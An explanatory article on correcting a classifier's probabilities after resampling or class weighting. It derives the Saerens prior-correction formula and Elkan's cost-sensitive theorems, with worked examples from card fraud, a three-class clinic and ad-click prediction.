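# Recovering true class probabilities after reweighting or resampling: the Saerens and Elkan corrections compared

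## What do reweighting and resampling do to a classifier's probabilities?

A probabilistic classifier estimates the probability that a case belongs to a class of interest, based on the case's features. For example, it might use the amount, hour and merchant of a card payment to estimate the probability of fraud. Cases in the class of interest are called positives, and the rest are called negatives. When positives are rare, people often change the mix of the training data by discarding negatives, duplicating positives or creating synthetic ones, or they give errors on positives a larger weight. The model then learns from data in which positives are far more common than in real use, so the probabilities it returns are too high.

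Two papers are usually cited for correcting these probabilities. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) asked how to change the number of negatives in a training set so that a standard classifier makes optimal decisions when one kind of error is worse than the other. He also proved how a probability must change when the proportion of positives changes. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) started with the example of medical studies that recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. They gave a formula that adjusts the outputs of a classifier trained on such data to the real frequency of the disease, and a way to estimate that frequency when it is unknown.

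### Posteriors, odds and calibration

Take a card company with a record of 100,000 transactions, 1,000 of them fraudulent. The class proportion of fraud (also called the prior or the base rate) is 1 percent. It is the share before anyone looks at the features. Dividing a probability by one minus itself gives the odds, so the odds of fraud are 0.01/0.99, or 1 to 99. What the company wants is the true posterior, p: the probability that a transaction is fraudulent given its features, in the population where the company will use the classifier. Bayes' rule links the two, and it is simplest in odds:

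p / (1 − p) = (odds of fraud before looking at the features) × (likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the observed features are among frauds than among legitimate transactions. If a pattern of features occurs in 27 percent of frauds and 3 percent of legitimate transactions, its likelihood ratio is 9. The posterior odds are then 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, so p is 1/12, or 8.3 percent. The pattern covers 270 frauds and 2,970 legitimate transactions, which gives the same answer. The probability is this low despite the likelihood ratio of 9 because legitimate transactions outnumber frauds 99 to 1.

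We can check a model's calibration, the match between its outputs and observed frequencies, even though we can't observe p for a single transaction. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) gives the example that about 30 percent of the cases to which a calibrated model assigns 0.3 should turn out positive. The idea comes from meteorology. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions when the forecast chance was 40 to 49 percent, or 53 percent of the time, so those forecasts were a little low. A calibrated model doesn't have to output p for each transaction. A model that returned 0.01 for all 100,000 transactions would be perfectly calibrated but useless to a fraud team.

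Training pushes a model's outputs towards p by minimising a loss. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that commonly used losses, such as cross-entropy and the Brier score (a squared error), are strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability achieves this minimum. For example, suppose the training data contain 100 transactions with identical features, one of which is a fraud. If the model outputs a fraud probability of s for all of them, the total cross-entropy is −log s − 99 log(1 − s), which is lowest at s = 0.01, the share of frauds among them. If someone has altered the training data, minimising a proper loss pushes the model towards the altered share instead.

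### Four ways to change the mix

Undersampling keeps every positive and a random fraction of the negatives, called the sampling rate, β. With β = 1/99, the card company keeps 1,000 of its 99,000 legitimate transactions and trains on 2,000 cases, half of them frauds. In general, the β that balances the classes is the number of positives divided by the number of negatives (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015, *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*). The company has to delete legitimate transactions at random so that the ones it keeps resemble the ones it deletes.

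Oversampling by duplication leaves the legitimate transactions unchanged and repeats each fraud 99 times, giving 198,000 rows. SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique that Chawla and colleagues published in 2002, adds new frauds instead of copies. It takes a real fraud x, randomly picks x′ from x's five nearest neighbours among the other frauds, and places a new case on the straight line between them at x + u(x′ − x), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works citing the original paper by November 2026, half of them outside computer science.

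Class weights change the loss but not the data. The company multiplies the loss on each fraud by 99. For the 100 identical transactions above, the total loss becomes −99 log s − 99 log(1 − s), and the s that minimizes it moves from 0.01 to 0.5. Training on 99 copies of the fraud would give the same loss.

Each method, set to full balance, multiplies the odds of fraud in training by 99, from 1/99 to 1. This factor is the weight ratio, w; for undersampling, w = 1/β. The methods differ in their side effects. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a re-evaluation of clinical prediction models, warns that undersampling can discard information, that duplication can lead a model to overfit the repeated cases, and that SMOTE can create patients with combinations of laboratory values that no real patient could have.

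People reweight or resample partly because accuracy is a poor guide when one class is rare. If 1 percent of transactions are fraudulent, a classifier that labels every transaction legitimate is right 99 percent of the time. Intharah and colleagues recall that on the mammogram data that motivated SMOTE, a decision tree reached about 97 percent accuracy, while always predicting the majority class would have scored 97.68 percent. Some learning algorithms do end up always predicting the common class. Elkan describes how C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, often prunes its tree to a single node that does this. Standard software also tends to label a case positive only when its probability is above 0.5, and few cases reach that when only 1 percent are positive. Balancing the data brings more of them over the threshold. Phelps and colleagues add the practical reason that complex models take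 a long time to fit to millions of rows, most of which belong to the common class.

### What an output of 0.5 means after balancing

The raw output, q, is the model's output after such training, before any correction. Suppose the company's classifier, trained on the balanced 2,000 cases, returns only four different values, and each value exactly matches the fraud rate among the training cases that receive it, so half the cases with q = 0.5 are frauds. Each legitimate training case represents 99 legitimate cases in the population, while each fraud represents only itself.

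| Raw output q | Frauds | Legitimate, in training | Legitimate, in population | True posterior p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 594 | 6 | 594 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 270 | 30 | 2,970 | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 0.04 | 36 | 864 | 85,536 | 0.04% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |

So a raw output of 0.5 means a true probability of 1 percent, the same as before the company looked at the transaction. An output of 0.9 means 8.3 percent, and 0.99 means 50 percent.

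Bayes' rule explains the pattern. Random deletion does not touch the features within either class, so the likelihood ratio of every case stays where it was. Only the first factor changes, from 1/99 to 1, and every raw output therefore has odds that are w = 99 times too high:

q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p)

Dividing by w takes the error out again, which in essence is what the prior correction does.

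The multiplier on the odds is constant, but the resulting change in percentage points is not. The slope that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues derive for this curve implies that, at β = 1/99, the gap is largest when the true posterior is about 9 percent and the raw output is about 91 percent. The gap closes as the true posterior approaches 0 or 1, so a company that looks only at its most obvious frauds and most clearly legitimate transactions might never notice the distortion.

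### The ranking stays the same

Multiplying all odds by the same positive number does not change their order. If one transaction has a higher true posterior than another, it also has a higher raw output, as the table shows. A fraud team that examines the 1,000 highest-ranked transactions each day will therefore choose the same ones whether it sorts by p or by q.

This is exact for the probabilities that a perfect model would return. For a model estimated from data, undersampling has two opposing effects. At β = 1/99 it stretches differences among cases with a true posterior below about 9 percent, by a factor approaching 99 near zero, which makes them easier to tell apart. It also shrinks the training set, which makes every estimate noisier. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues simulated one task with overlapping classes, 5 percent positives and 1,000 training cases. Their theory predicted a gain from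 balancing for 89 percent of the test points, and on those points the rank correlation between estimated and true posteriors rose from 0.30 to 0.75. On five real datasets, *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found that undersampling slightly lowered the average AUC of tree ensembles, from 0.850 to 0.839. The AUC is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. I would not count on balancing to improve or ruin a ranking.

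XGBoost's *Notes on Parameter Tuning*, written for users of that widely used boosted-tree library, says they can balance the class weights if they care only about AUC, but should not rebalance the data if they need the right probability.

### When the probability itself matters

Some uses, most clearly expected-cost calculations, need the probability itself and not just the ranking. In Elkan's table of benefits for card payments, refusing a fraud is worth $20 to the company, refusing a legitimate payment costs it $20 in annoyance, approving a fraud loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate payment earns 2 percent of it. If a classifier's raw output of 0.9 for a $100 payment were the true probability of fraud, refusing would gain $16 on average and approving would lose about $90. At the true posterior of 8.3 percent, refusing loses $16.67 on average and approving loses only $6.50,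 so the company should approve the payment.

Although the ranking is intact, the company can't fix its decisions by moving to a single new cut-off, because the right cut-off depends on the amount. With these benefits, refusal becomes the better choice above a true posterior of about 15 percent for a $100 payment and about 5.5 percent for a $500 one. To set a cut-off on q for every amount, the company would have to know how q relates to p, and it could then simply convert q to p.

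The error is easier to see in forecasts of totals. Adding up calibrated probabilities over all transactions gives the expected number of frauds, which is 1,000 in the last column of the table. The raw outputs add up to 12,515, so a manager who used them to staff an investigation team would hire for more than twelve times the real workload.

In medicine, a patient may be told the predicted probability directly, and reporting a 1 percent risk as 50 percent can lead to unnecessary treatment. Such uses are common. Intharah and colleagues randomly sampled 300 records of applied SMOTE work. Of the 289 that proved to be real applications, 137 involved a model meant to inform a decision about a person, such as a patient or a borrower.

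### Why the usual scores miss the error

Accuracy and F1 depend only on which cases fall above the cut-off. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) and recall (the share of positives that the model flags). Flagging transactions with q of at least 0.99 picks out the same 1,188 transactions, 594 of them frauds, as flagging those with p of at least 50 percent. Both rules have 99 percent accuracy and an F1 of 0.54, although p is correct and q is badly wrong. AUC is also identical because it depends only on the ranking.

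At a fixed cut-off of 0.5, F1 can improve while the probabilities get worse. In Liu's averages, undersampling raised F1 from 0.530 to 0.555 but more than tripled the calibration error. G-mean, the geometric mean of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, makes resampling look even better. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 636 pairings of a dataset with a learning method. SMOTE did better in 83.5 percent of them by G-mean but 49.7 percent by AUC, as one would expect if most of the gain came from shifting the cut-off.

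A calibration check would expose the problem if the test data kept their natural class proportions. On a balanced test set the company's model would pass, because 90 percent of the cases with an output of 0.9 really would be frauds there. Researchers often make the mistake of testing on resampled data. Of the 110 applications of SMOTE that Intharah and colleagues assessed from the full text, 46 reported results on test data that the researchers had resampled, and only 2 assessed calibration. None of the 71 empirical studies that the same survey drew from the literature on new resampling methods reports a calibration measure.

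## How does the Saerens formula undo a change in class proportions?

Saerens and colleagues state the correction for any number of classes, and the card company needs only the two-class case. They derive it by applying Bayes' rule twice, once to the training data and once to the population where the classifier will work. The derivation assumes that the features have the same distribution within each class in both places. Frauds in the balanced training set must look like frauds in live traffic, and the same is true of legitimate payments, but the proportions of the two can differ. Saerens and colleagues call this a natural requirement. It holds when people choose training examples by class label alone.

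### From Bayes' rule to the formula

Class i makes up a share τᵢ of the training data and πᵢ of the target population. The classifier's raw output for the class is qᵢ, and the true posterior is pᵢ. The density of the features x within class i is fᵢ(x), which measures how often members of that class look like x. This density is assumed to be the same in the training data and the population. The overall density of x across all classes differs, and is m_train(x) in the training data and m(x) in the population.

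If the raw output is exactly right for the training data, Bayes' rule there is qᵢ = τᵢ fᵢ(x) / m_train(x). In the population it is pᵢ = πᵢ fᵢ(x) / m(x). Solving each for the within-class density gives

fᵢ(x) = qᵢ × m_train(x) / τᵢ

fᵢ(x) = pᵢ × m(x) / πᵢ

The left-hand sides are equal, so the right-hand sides are too, and therefore

pᵢ = [m_train(x) / m(x)] × (πᵢ / τᵢ) × qᵢ

The within-class density has dropped out. This is what makes the correction practical, because estimating the density of an X-ray image, or of a payment with hundreds of fields, is very hard. The factor in square brackets is still unknown, but it is the same for every class, and the posteriors must add up to 1. That fixes it at 1 / Σⱼ (πⱼ / τⱼ) qⱼ, and the result is the prior correction:

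pᵢ = (πᵢ / τᵢ) qᵢ / Σⱼ (πⱼ / τⱼ) qⱼ

The Saerens formula multiplies each class's predicted probability by the ratio of that class's new share to its old share, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1.

We can check the step that removes the square brackets with the card company's numbers. A raw output of 0.9 occurred in 300 of the 2,000 cases in the balanced training set (15 percent) and in 3,240 of the 100,000 transactions in the population (3.24 percent), so it is 4.63 times as common in training. The formula gives the same ratio without any counting, as 1 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 1.98 × 0.1) = 1 / 0.216 = 4.63. Multiplying 4.63 by 0.02 and by 0.9 gives 8.3 percent, as before.

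Saerens and colleagues state the formula clearly in their 2002 paper, but it is older than the paper, and they call it a "well-known formula". In the abstract, they use "our original method" only for a procedure that estimates the new class proportions from unlabelled cases when those proportions are unknown. They also discuss a statistical test for whether the proportions have changed.

### A case with three classes

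Suppose a clinic trains a classifier on equal numbers of healthy patients, patients with a common disease and patients with a rare one. Among the clinic's actual patients, 90 percent are healthy, 9 percent have the common disease and 1 percent have the rare one. For one patient, the classifier's raw outputs are 0.2 for healthy, 0.3 for the common disease and 0.5 for the rare one.

| Class | Training share τ | True share π | π / τ | Raw output q | Product | Corrected p |
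|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1/3 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 0.2 | 0.540 | 0.849 |
| Common disease | 1/3 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.081 | 0.127 |
| Rare disease | 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 1 | 0.636 | 1 |

The correction changes the most probable class from the rare disease to healthy. The features still count as evidence for the rare disease, since its corrected probability of 2.4 percent is more than twice its prior probability of 1 percent.

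The common disease's raw output of 0.3 is below its training share of one third, yet its corrected probability of 12.7 percent is above its true share of 9 percent. The features are slight evidence against the common disease in the training set, where healthy people and rare cases are equally common and the rare disease fits this patient best. In the clinic, nearly everybody is healthy, and the features fit the common disease 1.5 times as well as they fit good health. This reversal can't happen with two classes, because each class has only one alternative.

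### Two classes: divide the odds or shift the logit

With only positives and negatives, write τ and π for the positive class's shares. Dividing the corrected probability of a positive by that of a negative removes the sum in the denominator:

p / (1 − p) = [q / (1 − q)] / w, where w = [τ / (1 − τ)] / [π / (1 − π)]

For the company, this weight ratio is 99, as before. Solving for the probability gives p = q / (q + w(1 − q)).

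Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

logit(p) = logit(q) − ln w

For the company, the correction subtracts ln 99, or about 4.6, from the logit of every transaction, whatever its features. A raw output of 0.9 has a logit of 2.2, which becomes −2.4 and converts back to a probability of 8.3 percent, the same result as before.

This form is convenient for logistic regression, which models the logit as an intercept plus a weighted sum of the features. Subtracting ln w from the intercept corrects every prediction without changing the coefficients. Phelps and colleagues note that this adjustment is equivalent to applying the formula to the model's outputs. With more than two classes, the correction adds ln(πᵢ / τᵢ) to each class's score before the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities summing to 1. In the clinic's example, the three added terms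 are about 0.99, −1.31 and −3.51.

### Why class weights act like new proportions

Class weights delete and duplicate nothing, so it isn't obvious that a formula about class shares should apply to them. The example of the 100 identical transactions generalises to show why it does. Let a fraction p of the cases with the same features be positive, and let the model output s for all of them. With a weight of w on positives, the average cross-entropy is

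R(s) = −w p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s)

Its slope is −wp / s + (1 − p) / (1 − s). Setting the slope to zero gives wp(1 − s) = (1 − p)s, and the solution is the raw output of a model that has minimised the weighted loss at this point:

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

The second derivative, wp / s² + (1 − p) / (1 − s)², is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum. The odds of this q are w times the odds of p, which is the effect of a change in class proportions. The same proof appears in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), with the inverse, p = q / (w − (w − 1)q), and a warning that the result describes the ideal minimiser. A model fitted to limited data may not be calibrated, before or after the conversion.

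The Brier score leads to the same equation as cross-entropy when we set the slope of its weighted loss, wp(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s², to zero. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, proved the same result for every differentiable, strictly proper loss with two classes. The slope of any such loss is −k(s)(1 − s) on a positive and k(s)s on a negative, where k(s) is a positive function that depends on the loss. Because k(s) multiplies both terms, it cancels when we set the sum of the weighted slopes to zero, which leaves the equation above.

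That paper uses β₁ for the weight on positives when the two weights sum to 1, so w = β₁ / (1 − β₁), whereas other papers use β for a sampling rate. When a case has an even chance of being positive, the best output under weighting is β₁. For example, at β₁ = 0.99 (w = 99), a transaction with an even chance of being fraud gets a raw output of 0.99, which matches the company's table.

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding minimiser for several classes, in which each class's output is its weight times its true posterior, divided by the sum of those products. For the clinic's patient, weights of 1, 10 and 90 turn (0.849, 0.127, 0.024) back into (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). These weights are inversely proportional to the true shares, so applying them to all the clinic's patients has the same effect on the ideal outputs as recruiting equal numbers from each class.

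In the Saerens formula, the training share τ has to be the share after weighting. The company's 1,000 frauds at weight 99 count as 99,000, against 99,000 legitimate payments, so τ is 0.5. If someone counts the rows instead, τ and π are both 1 percent, so every ratio is 1 and the formula returns the uncorrected output.

### One rule for sampling and weighting

Sampling and weighting combine by multiplication. Among cases with the same features, suppose a procedure keeps each positive at a rate r₊ and gives it weight c₊ in the loss, with r₋ and c₋ for negatives. A rate above 1 means copies. Positives then contribute to the loss in proportion to r₊ c₊ p and negatives in proportion to r₋ c₋ (1 − p), so the same minimisation gives

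w = (r₊ × c₊) / (r₋ × c₋)

Only the ratio of the two class weights matters. A common convention sets each class's weight to the number of cases divided by twice the size of the class. For the company, this gives 50 for frauds and about 0.505 for legitimate payments, so w is again 99.

The table applies the rule to the company's 1,000 frauds and 99,000 legitimate payments.

| What the company does | r₊ | c₊ | r₋ | c₋ | w | True p when q = 0.5 |
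|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersamples to balance | 1 | 1 | 1/99 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Repeats each fraud 99 times | 99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Weights frauds by 99 | 1 | 99 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Keeps 1 in 9 legitimate payments, weights frauds by 11 | 1 | 11 | 1/9 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Undersamples to balance, also weights frauds by 99 | 1 | 99 | 1/99 | 1 | 9,801 | 0.01% |
| Undersamples to balance, weights legitimate payments by 99 | 1 | 1 | 1/99 | 99 | 1 | 50% |

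The mistake in the fifth row is easy to make. One person computes the class weights from the original counts, another adds undersampling to speed up training, and the two adjustments multiply. Correcting by a factor of 99 then still leaves the odds 99 times too high.

The first three rows share one w, but the resulting models may not be equally good. Caplin and colleagues observe that the formulas for resampling and weighting are mathematically equivalent, though the first comes from Bayes' rule and the second from optimisation. Both treatments also affect training, so one could produce a calibrated model where the other doesn't.

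The rates are harder to count when a method draws cases with replacement. A random forest averages many decision trees, each trained on its own random redraw of the data. In the balanced version, each of the company's trees would get 1,000 draws from the frauds and 1,000 from the 99,000 legitimate payments. In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) use the chance that a case enters a tree's sample at least once as its rate. This is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.632, for a fraud and about 0.01 for a legitimate payment. That makes w about 63, and they conclude that the usual undersampling formula, which takes r₊ to be 1, is wrong for this method. But a fraud appears once per tree on average and a legitimate payment 1/99 times, so w is 99 if we count copies, as the rule above does for duplication.

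Dividing the odds by 63 turns a raw output of 0.9 into 12.5 percent, while dividing by 99 turns it into 8.3 percent. A loss that sums over rows counts each repeated row as another case, which favours 99. The answer is less clear for a tree grown until its leaves are pure, because repeats don't change its leaf values. Phelps and colleagues did not investigate the effect of repeats. An ordinary random forest trained on already undersampled data is simpler, because rows in both classes have the same 0.632 chance of appearing in a tree's sample, and the chance cancels.

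### The undersampling formula

With r₊ = 1 and r₋ = β, the rule gives w = 1/β. Substituting this into the odds form gives p / (1 − p) = βq / (1 − q), and solving for p gives

p = βq / (βq − q + 1)

This is the formula of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. Papers on imbalanced data often credit it to another 2015 article, which the same three researchers wrote with Reid Johnson.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues derive the formula from a slightly different starting point. They give each case a variable s, equal to 1 if the case survives the deletion and 0 if it doesn't, and assume that the chance of survival depends only on the class. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a positive among the survivors is then p / (p + β(1 − p)), and solving for p gives the formula. Their assumption about survival plays the same role as the assumption in Saerens and colleagues that the within-class densities don't change.

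This version requires only β, which the person who deleted the data should know, but it recovers the posterior for the dataset before deletion. If the company's record has 1 percent fraud but live traffic has 0.5 percent, the user must divide the odds by a further 199/99, for a total w of 199. A raw output of 0.9 then corresponds to a fraud probability of 4.3 percent, about half the result of correcting with β alone. Applying the Saerens formula directly with τ = 0.5 and π = 0.005 gives the same answer.

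### The same formula in click prediction

Online advertising has the same problem on a much larger scale. Most people who see an advertisement don't click on it, so negative examples are abundant and discarding some of them loses little information. The click probability itself matters because the auction uses it to decide which advertisements to show.

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), by He and colleagues, describes a click-prediction system trained after discarding a share of the non-clicks. They correct the model's predictions with q = p / (p + (1 − p)/w). In their notation, p is the model's prediction on the downsampled data, q is the corrected probability, and w is the fraction of non-clicks kept, called β here. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by w gives the formula of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. The correction is large at typical click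 rates. For example, keeping 1 percent of the non-clicks raises a click rate of 0.1 percent to 9.1 percent.

In *Ad Click Prediction*, McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013) at Google corrected for sampling by weighting the loss. They kept every search query in which the user clicked at least one advertisement and a fraction r of the queries with no click, then multiplied the loss on every event from the no-click queries by 1/r. Each event's expected contribution to the loss is therefore the same as it would be without sampling. This is the last row of the table, where w = 1 and the predictions need no correction afterwards. They report that even fairly aggressive sampling had a very mild effect on accuracy.

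Dividing by a single w would fail under their design because an unclicked advertisement's chance of being kept depends on more than its class. It is always kept if the user clicked another advertisement in the same query, and otherwise it is kept with probability r. Weighting still works because each event gets a weight based on its own chance of being kept.

With weighting, if each surviving negative stands for 99 others, the fit depends heavily on which ones happened to survive. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* covers sampling rates that vary from case to case. It proves that, with rare events, the information about a model's parameters is tied to the small number of positives. This justifies discarding negatives, though cutting them down to the number of positives does lose information. The paper derives the best sampling probabilities for the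 weighted estimator, then improves on that estimator's efficiency by correcting the log odds instead of weighting. When the rate is a known function of the features, β(x), the correction is still a shift of the logit, but its size differs between cases: logit(p) = logit(q) + ln β(x).

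## What did Elkan prove about weighting examples by cost?

Elkan arrived at class proportions by studying how to make decisions. A standard classifier predicts the more probable class, which amounts to a cut-off of 0.5. His Theorem 1 shows how to change the training data so that this cut-off minimizes the expected cost of misclassification. He needed Theorem 2, the rule for correcting probabilities, to prove Theorem 1.

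### The cost matrix and the decision threshold

Class 1 is the positive class and class 0 is the negative class. In each cost c, the first subscript is the predicted class and the second is the true class, so c10 is the cost of a false alarm and c01 is the cost of a miss.

| | Actually negative | Actually positive |
|---|---|---|
| Predict negative | c00 | c01 |
| Predict positive | c10 | c11 |

If a case is positive with probability p, predicting positive costs (1 − p)c10 + p c11 on average, and predicting negative costs (1 − p)c00 + p c01. Predicting positive is therefore at least as cheap when

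(1 − p)(c10 − c00) ≤ p(c01 − c11)

The two sides are equal at the decision threshold:

p* = (c10 − c00) / (c10 − c00 + c01 − c11)

The formula requires what Elkan calls the reasonableness conditions, c10 > c00 and c01 > c11, which means that a wrong label must cost more than the right one for cases of either class. If only the first condition fails, the best policy is to label every case positive, and if only the second fails, it is to label every case negative.

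For a card payment of A dollars, his benefit table gives the threshold p* = (20 + 0.02A) / (40 + 1.02A). This produces the thresholds of 15 percent for a $100 payment and 5.5 percent for a $500 payment. As the amount grows, the threshold falls towards 2 percent, so it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is almost certainly legitimate.

Elkan prefers to count benefits rather than costs, because people who write down costs tend to measure them from different baselines. His example is the German credit dataset, whose matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the customer would have repaid. If the bank has one customer in each of the four cases, it gains 1 from the repaid loan and loses 5 on the default, for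 a net change of −4. If it instead has four customers who all borrow and repay, it gains 4. The two scenarios differ by 8, but the matrix gives them total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

The mistake distorts the bank's accounts but doesn't change its decisions. If refusing a loan costs 0, a default costs 5 and a repaid loan costs −1, the threshold for refusing is (0 + 1) / (0 + 1 + 5 − 0), or 1/6. The published matrix gives the same threshold because the formula uses only the differences within each column, and changing a column's baseline doesn't affect them.

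### Theorem 2: a new probability for a new base rate

Suppose a classifier estimates that a case is positive with probability p, which is correct for a population where a share b of the cases is positive. Elkan's Theorem 2 gives the correct probability p′ for the same case in a population where that share is b′. Here p applies to the training population, so it corresponds to the raw output q, and p′ corresponds to the true posterior. Like Saerens and colleagues, Elkan assumes that the features have the same distribution within each class in both populations.

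The proof uses the ratio r of how common the features are among negatives to how common they are among positives. Bayes' rule in the training population becomes

p = b / (b + (1 − b)r)

and solving for r gives

r = b(1 − p) / (p(1 − b))

By assumption r is the same in the new population, so p′ = b′ / (b′ + (1 − b′)r). Putting in the value of r and multiplying top and bottom by p(1 − b) gives

p′ = b′p(1 − b) / (b′p(1 − b) + (1 − b′)b(1 − p))

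When we multiply out the denominator, two terms in bb′p cancel. What remains is Theorem 2:

p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

For the card company's raw output of 0.9, with b = 0.5 and b′ = 0.01, the numerator is 0.0045 and the denominator is 0.054, which gives 8.3 percent. The Saerens formula gave the same result because the two formulas are equivalent when there are two classes.

Elkan notes that the two feature probabilities can't be computed separately, because there are more unknowns than equations, but their ratio is enough. He also stresses that the theorem is about true probabilities and assumes nothing about how a classifier estimates them, so if p is wrong, p′ will be wrong too. When the base rate b′ is unknown at training time, he suggests a balanced training set. The formula then simplifies to p′ = b′p / (1 − p + 2b′p − b′), and b′ can be filled in later.

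### Theorem 1: how many negatives to keep

Theorem 1 is easier to derive from the odds form of the correction, in which a change in class proportions multiplies every case's odds by the same factor. If someone multiplies the number of negatives by m, that factor is 1/m. Let p be a case's probability in the data as collected and p′ its probability after the change. Then

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] / m

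The learner predicts positive when its output is above its own threshold p0, which is usually 0.5. We want this to happen exactly when the probability in the original data is above p*. Setting p = p* and p′ = p0 and solving for m gives Theorem 1:

m = [p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p0) / p0]

Elkan proves it by solving Theorem 2 for b′, which takes more algebra and gives the same factor.

Suppose a miss costs the company 9, a false alarm costs 1 and correct decisions cost nothing. Then p* = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. With p0 = 0.5, the factor is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, so the company should cut its 99,000 legitimate payments to 11,000 and keep all 1,000 frauds. A payment with a 10 percent chance of being fraud has odds of 1/9. After the cut, its odds are 1 and the learner's raw output for it is 0.5, equal to the learner's threshold.

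The factor does not depend on the class proportions of the original data. The right training set here is 8.3 percent fraud, and the balanced set of 2,000 would be right only if a miss cost 99 times as much as a false alarm. The balanced classifier gave a raw output of 0.9 to a group of 3,240 payments, 270 of them frauds, so a cut-off of 0.5 flags them all. At a cost of 9 per miss and 1 per false alarm, the 2,970 false alarms cost 2,970, while letting the whole group through would have cost 270 × 9 = 2,430.

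Theorem 1 doesn't specify how to change the number of negatives, so weighting, deleting and duplicating them are all valid ways to do it. Elkan warns that choosing cases by a fixed rule can reduce variance but introduces bias if the rule is correlated with some property of the cases.

A classifier trained this way has the costs built into its outputs, so its odds are w = 9 times too high. Dividing the odds by 9 recovers the posterior odds. If the cost of a miss later rises to 20, the company doesn't have to retrain. The new p* is 1/21, which is odds of 1/20, so the cut-off on the raw output moves to odds of 9/20, or a probability of 0.31.

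### Why Elkan advised against rebalancing

Elkan proved how to rebalance a training set correctly, but he recommended against doing it. His argument is simplest for Bayesian classifiers, which learn the distribution of the features in each class separately, take the class proportions from the training set, and combine the two with Bayes' rule. Deleting negatives at random changes only the proportions, apart from some added noise. A cut-off of 0.5 after rebalancing then selects the same cases as a cut-off of p* before it, and there is little reason to expect better decisions from one base rate than from another.

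The formula can do harm with naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. Naive Bayes usually ranks cases well, but its probabilities tend to be too extreme. Suppose two columns of the company's data carry the same information. Naive Bayes counts the evidence twice, so a likelihood ratio of 9 becomes 81 and a fraud probability of 8.3 percent becomes 45 percent. With costs of 9 and 1, the company should flag payments with a true likelihood ratio of at least 11, since 11/99 = 1/9. Naive Bayes gives a payment at that limit odds of 121/99, or a probability of 55 percent, so the right cut-off on its output is 0.55. Cutting the negatives to a ninth and keeping the cut-off at 0.5 would flag payments with a true fraud probability as low as 3.2 percent. Elkan recommends trying different cut-offs on held-out data, which would find 0.55 here.

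Elkan makes a similar argument about how decision trees choose their splits. He generally advises training on the data as given and then applying the costs to the estimated probabilities, after smoothing the estimates or tuning the threshold if necessary.

Some later evidence supports Elkan. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, compared sampling, moving the threshold and adjusting the cost matrix. All three produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged. They therefore offered the same trade-offs, and moving the threshold takes the least work.

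Autor and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays and small photographs, mostly with a weight of 99 on one class, and compared them with networks trained without weights whose outputs they converted afterwards. The unweighted networks had a lower average weighted loss in every application, by 7 percent for pneumonia and 27 percent for photographs of cats. The gain in the final classifications was smaller, and there was none for two of the X-ray conditions. When they left the outputs unconverted, weighted training did better than unweighted training.

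Their explanation is that heavy weights reduce how much the network can lower its loss by learning. At w = 99, the network should output 0.92 for a patient with a 10 percent chance of pneumonia and 0.999 for one with a 90 percent chance, so the loss hardly changes if it fails to tell them apart. They allow that weighting might help on tasks where the early learning is easy, because it has the opposite effect for probabilities near 0 or 1.

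The advice depends on the model being able to represent the true posterior. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, shows that thresholding a maximum-likelihood estimate is optimal in the limit of large data if the model includes the true posterior. If it doesn't, thresholding is suboptimal and the best fit varies with the cost ratio. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship must be wrong somewhere, and the weights influence where. The paper favors weighted likelihood because of this result and tests on real data. Someone with a small logistic regression and strong reasons to doubt its form therefore has more reason to use cost weights than someone with a flexible model and plenty of data.

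### Costs that differ from case to case

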